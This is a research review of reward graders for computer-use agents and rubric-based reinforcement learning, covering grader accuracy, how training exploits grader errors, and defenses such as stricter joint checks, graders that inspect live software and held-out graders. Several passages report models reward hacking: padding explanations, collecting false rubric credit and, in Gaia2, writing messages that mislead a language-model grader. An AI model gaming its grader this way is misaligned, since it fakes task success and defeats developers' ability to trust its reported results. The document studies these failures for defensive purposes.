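*CUARewardBench* (2025) tests graders on recorded OSWorld runs by seven agents. People labelled 272 runs as successes or failures and 346 single actions as good or bad. They chose good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that looked reasonable, so graders probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary actions.

Shang and colleagues report results on single actions for two prompts. One instructs the grader to reflect on a step, and the other to analyse the whole run and find the first error.

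| Grader | Good actions recognised | Bad actions caught | All actions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reflection prompt | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5, whole-run prompt | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reflection prompt | 95.1% | 36.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, whole-run prompt | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, adaptive groups | 88.5% | 73.2% | 81.2% |

With the reflection prompt, Qwen3.6-27B passed almost two thirds of the bad actions. Shang and colleagues' adaptive groups doubled the share it caught, but the whole-run prompt caught nearly as many. The main advantage of the groups is that the grader catches bad actions without rejecting 30% of the good ones.

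Graders judge whole runs more accurately, and the best model in OSReward is right about 90% of the time. Scripts also make mistakes. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites an audit of five computer-use benchmarks that found 15.3% of 150 sampled "fail" verdicts were wrong.

### Why passing bad actions is the greater danger

PRO-CUA's training suggested that a lenient grader does little harm if it still rejects some of the worse actions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes* cites a simple mathematical model in which training still produces the right behaviour despite random grader errors, as long as the grader passes correct outputs more often than incorrect ones.

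Graders tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose the correct action is to click "Save", but the grader passes every click on "Save draft" and only 95% of clicks on "Save". Training then favours "Save draft", and the more often the agent clicks it, the more false rewards it collects. If the grader wrongly rejects a correct action, training makes that action rarer, so the error comes up less often. The error can still do serious harm if the task has only one right action.

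A grader's accuracy before training can therefore overstate its accuracy later, when the agent's remaining mistakes are mostly ones the grader misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, adds that a consistent error matters only if the agent can find the behaviour that triggers it. The agent can learn that behaviour from demonstrations. In one experiment the review covers, six models learned from demonstrations, 1.2% of which contained hacking, and two began hacking within 100 reinforcement learning updates.

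Errors also add up when a grader makes many judgements. Suppose all eight runs in a group fail completely, and the grader wrongly gives credit in 5% of its judgements. With one verdict per run, 34% of such groups contain a false credit, compared with 98% when each run is graded on ten criteria. Because GRPO amplifies small differences within a group, finer rewards can produce a training signal that consists entirely of grader errors.

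Summing step scores also rewards an agent for adding bad actions to a run, because the grader approves some of them. If each approved action scores one point, a run of 12 good actions scores 11.4 on average at Qwen3.6-27B's error rates with the reflection prompt. The same run with 28 bad actions added scores 29.2. Averaging the scores over the run removes this incentive, since the longer run then gets 0.73 and the shorter one 0.95.

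### Training against a checklist

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how exploitation grows during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria. A grader marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

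The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria in each field. The panel consisted of three leading models from different companies and was not used in training.

Every 25 updates, the researchers looked at the criteria the model had newly gained credit for. The table shows the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected.

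| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, most of the credit the model had newly gained was false. The weak grader's scores kept rising, while the panel's scores peaked partway through and then fell. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates, then lost a quarter of its improvement by update 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving and reached 0.316. The researchers trained only once in each setting, but models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in false credit on medical questions.

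The false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- The answer met only part of a criterion. In the shop, this would be like passing "the price is 19.99 and the change is saved" because the form shows 19.99.
- The grader assumed something that the answer did not state.
- The grader accepted something related to the criterion but different from it.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A better grader of this kind therefore seems to make the same types of error, but less often.

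The strong grader also could not correct for what the rubrics left out. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The problem is a mis-specified reward rather than a grader error, and lists of milestones can have the same problem.

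### An experiment with an exact true score

A reference panel can be wrong too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a task whose true score a program can calculate exactly. An access policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must explain each decision by naming the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

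The true score combines precision (the share of named features that matter) with recall (how much of a minimal set the explanation covers). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 updates with different flawed graders and recorded the true score throughout. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two training runs.

| Grader used in training | True score on new policies |
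|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.731 |
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 |
| Exact score with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Score based on a language model's reading of the explanation | 0.865 |

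The grader that checked only whether the named features were enough did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, since naming nearly every feature almost guarantees including the necessary ones. In the first run, this grader gave a score of 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Rewarding recall alone led to the same padding.

Rewarding only the right decision failed for a different reason. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so 137 of the 150 updates had no training signal.

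Random errors also did harm when they affected many features. With ten features, each graded wrongly 15% of the time, about 80% of explanations contained at least one grading error, and the true score fell below its starting value.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared graders by how often each rated the worse of two explanations higher. At the same error rate, graders that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. But the researchers also cite an experiment on school mathematics in which random false rejections did more harm than random false approvals. False approvals seem most dangerous when the agent can produce them at will, as it can by padding.

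In ten further comparisons with other software and model settings, the grader that ignored padding always led to a lower true score than the exact one, though the difference was clear in only seven. The loss was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. One model lost almost nothing until they gave it more initial training, after which it lost 0.09. A more capable agent may therefore exploit a flaw that a weaker one does not find.

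### Few cases from interface training

Few cases have been documented in agents that operate software. One comes from Gaia2, a simulated phone that the agent controls through text commands instead of clicks (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning with a grader that combined fixed rules with a language model's judgement. In search tasks, the agent learned to write messages that misled the language model into passing wrong answers. The researchers then added a general check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later experiments.

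The clearest report on whether agents that work through the screen exploit grader errors is *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes an agent trained with models that graded the outcomes of its web tasks. Its developers inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking. They suggest that task completion is easier to judge than the quality of a text because it is more concrete. But manual inspection can miss subtle errors, particularly if the screenshots do not show what went wrong.

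The literature seems to contain no clear cases of interface agents exploiting step graders. GUI-Shepherd trained an agent on a step grader's verdicts, with no reward for success, and the agent's success rate still rose, so any exploitation did not outweigh the benefit. But most interface experiments are short and report only the final success rate, which would not show whether exploitation had cut an improvement from ten points to eight.

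Training on a grader's scores has also failed in other fields. In one case listed in *Checking the Checkers*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when it was trained on a step grader's scores for whole answers. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot trained to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model judging success from images. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. Like a grader that reads screenshots, this one could mistake a task that looked finished for one that was.

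### More components, or a success that is harder to fake

Hu and colleagues warn in their survey that overly dense rewards lead to reward hacking. Each added component is another grader that the agent might exploit. But an agent that has to satisfy several checks at once will find it harder to fake a success.

Suppose a reward has three components, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly crediting a failed run. The run has a 49% chance of earning some undeserved reward if the components are added, but only a 0.8% chance if they are multiplied, because all three must then be wrong.

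The experiments fit this distinction. Mahmoud and colleagues' reward added up the criteria, so their model could collect false credit on one criterion at a time. In the access-policy task, requiring precision as well as recall removed the benefit of padding. The exploit in Gaia2 arose in search tasks, where a run needs only one action that changes anything to succeed. In longer tasks, a fake success would also have had to match several other required actions.

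*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that joint checks help. A program generated 500 faulty tool commands and passed them to a checker that grew stricter in stages. The checker accepted 437 when it looked only for the required fields, 374 when it also checked the tool's name, 187 when it also checked the values, and none with all the checks in place.

Combining several checks catches more grader errors only if the checks fail in different cases. Three models that read the same screenshot may all accept an unsaved price of 19.99 as saved, while a query to the shop's database would return the price actually stored. Multiplying the reward components also brings back groups of attempts that all receive the same reward and so provide no training signal, a problem that finer rewards were meant to solve.

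### Graders that inspect the software

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, give the grader its own access to the software after a run. Their system, VAGEN, works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and looks at the final screenshot. The summary leaves out the agent's plans, which may be mistaken.
2. If that is not enough, it looks at earlier screenshots.
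3. If it is still unsure, it runs commands or clicks through the software. In the shop, it could reload the product's page to see whether the new price is still there.

The researchers compared VAGEN's verdicts with human judgements of OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. VAGEN judged 92.9% of the runs correctly, compared with 84.7% for a grader that used the same underlying model but read only the recorded actions and screenshots. Of the runs that VAGEN passed, 6% had actually failed, about half the share for the other grader.

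Training UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GRPO on about 6,000 generated tasks raised its success rate on OSWorld from 22.4% to 34.3% when VAGEN was the grader. With the next-best grader, which also interacts with the software, the model reached 30.5%, or about 14 fewer tasks completed. VAGEN's drawback is that it took an average of 17.4 steps to judge a run, while the agent took 28.5 to carry it out.

*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the checking needed by training a small model to decide what to check and when to stop. A second model, which stays fixed during training, carries out the checks in the live software. The small model's reward depends on whether its verdict matches a script's, and skipping inspection increases both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one.

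The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the scripts on 74.1% of runs, averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks. GPT-5.4, given worked examples and the same means of inspection, agreed on 68.7%. Nearly all of the difference came from phone and web tasks. On desktop tasks, VeriCUA agreed with the scripts on 82.0% of runs and GPT-5.4 on 81.4%. Without live inspection, VeriCUA's agreement on desktop tasks fell to 74.1%.

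Training an agent with this grader raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts from 43.9% to 47.1%. That is nine more tasks out of 280, but only four more than with an untrained version of the same grader. The grader inspected the live software in only about 4% of cases during this training, so better judgement of the recorded evidence probably explains more of the improvement than inspection does.

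A grader can also decline to give a verdict. *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on a different system with the same name, reports that its grader passed 13.9% of failed OSWorld runs, compared with 27.9% for a model that judged without inspecting the software. The grader left 22% of the runs undecided. Counting these as failures avoids false rewards but denies credit to some successful runs.

### Testing graders before training

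A developer can look for a grader's mistakes before an agent finds them. Ray's method generates outputs that are wrong in known ways and runs them through a loose and a strict version of the same grader. The loose versions accepted 83% of wrong answers in mathematics, 87% of wrong tool commands and 56% of wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none of them. In 94 of 100 trials, an automatic search needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that the loose mathematics grader would accept. Ray did not train a language model, so these figures don't measure how much damage the flaws would do in training.

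Arunkumar and colleagues' results suggest testing graders on pairs of outputs. Their language-model grader gave overly high scores at the start of training, so training seemed likely to exploit it. But it rarely preferred the worse of two explanations, and training with it worked about as well as training with the exact score. For the price change, a developer could pair a saved price with an unsaved one, 19.99 with 1999, and the right chair with the wrong one.

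### Held-out graders and early stopping

Testing cannot cover every behaviour that an agent will discover. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that developers cannot tell which approved outputs are wrong, even from complete training records, if those records contain no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. If the grader passed two runs, the records look the same whether both succeeded or only one did. Developers therefore need a second source of judgement that they do not use as a reward.

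Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a second grader in this way. Their models had to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". A loose checker tested only whether the output gave each train's direction correctly, so a plain list of the eastbound trains also passed. A stricter checker renamed the trains first, which makes such a list fail but leaves a real rule valid. When the researchers trained a model with the loose checker, a gap between its scores on the two checkers appeared partway through training and kept growing. An identical model trained with the strict checker showed almost no gap.

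A held-out grader also shows when to stop training. In all of Mahmoud and colleagues' main experiments, the training reward peaked at or near the end, so it never showed that the model had begun to get worse. The panel's scores did, but producing them required three expensive models to judge every criterion.

The researchers also found a signal that doesn't require the panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to give those answers without the rubric. This gap normally narrows as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training. In all four main experiments, it was smallest within 100 updates of the point where the panel's score peaked. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* implies that no such signal can be reliable in every case, so occasional checks by an independent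 grader are still necessary.

For an interface agent, a developer could let a model grade most of the training tasks and set aside a few hundred script-graded tasks as a check. If the model grader's scores rise while the scripts' scores fall, the developer should stop training. Stopping preserves the best version so far, but it does not make up for a poor grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' work, the model trained with a weak grader had a lower best score on HealthBench than the model trained with a strong one.
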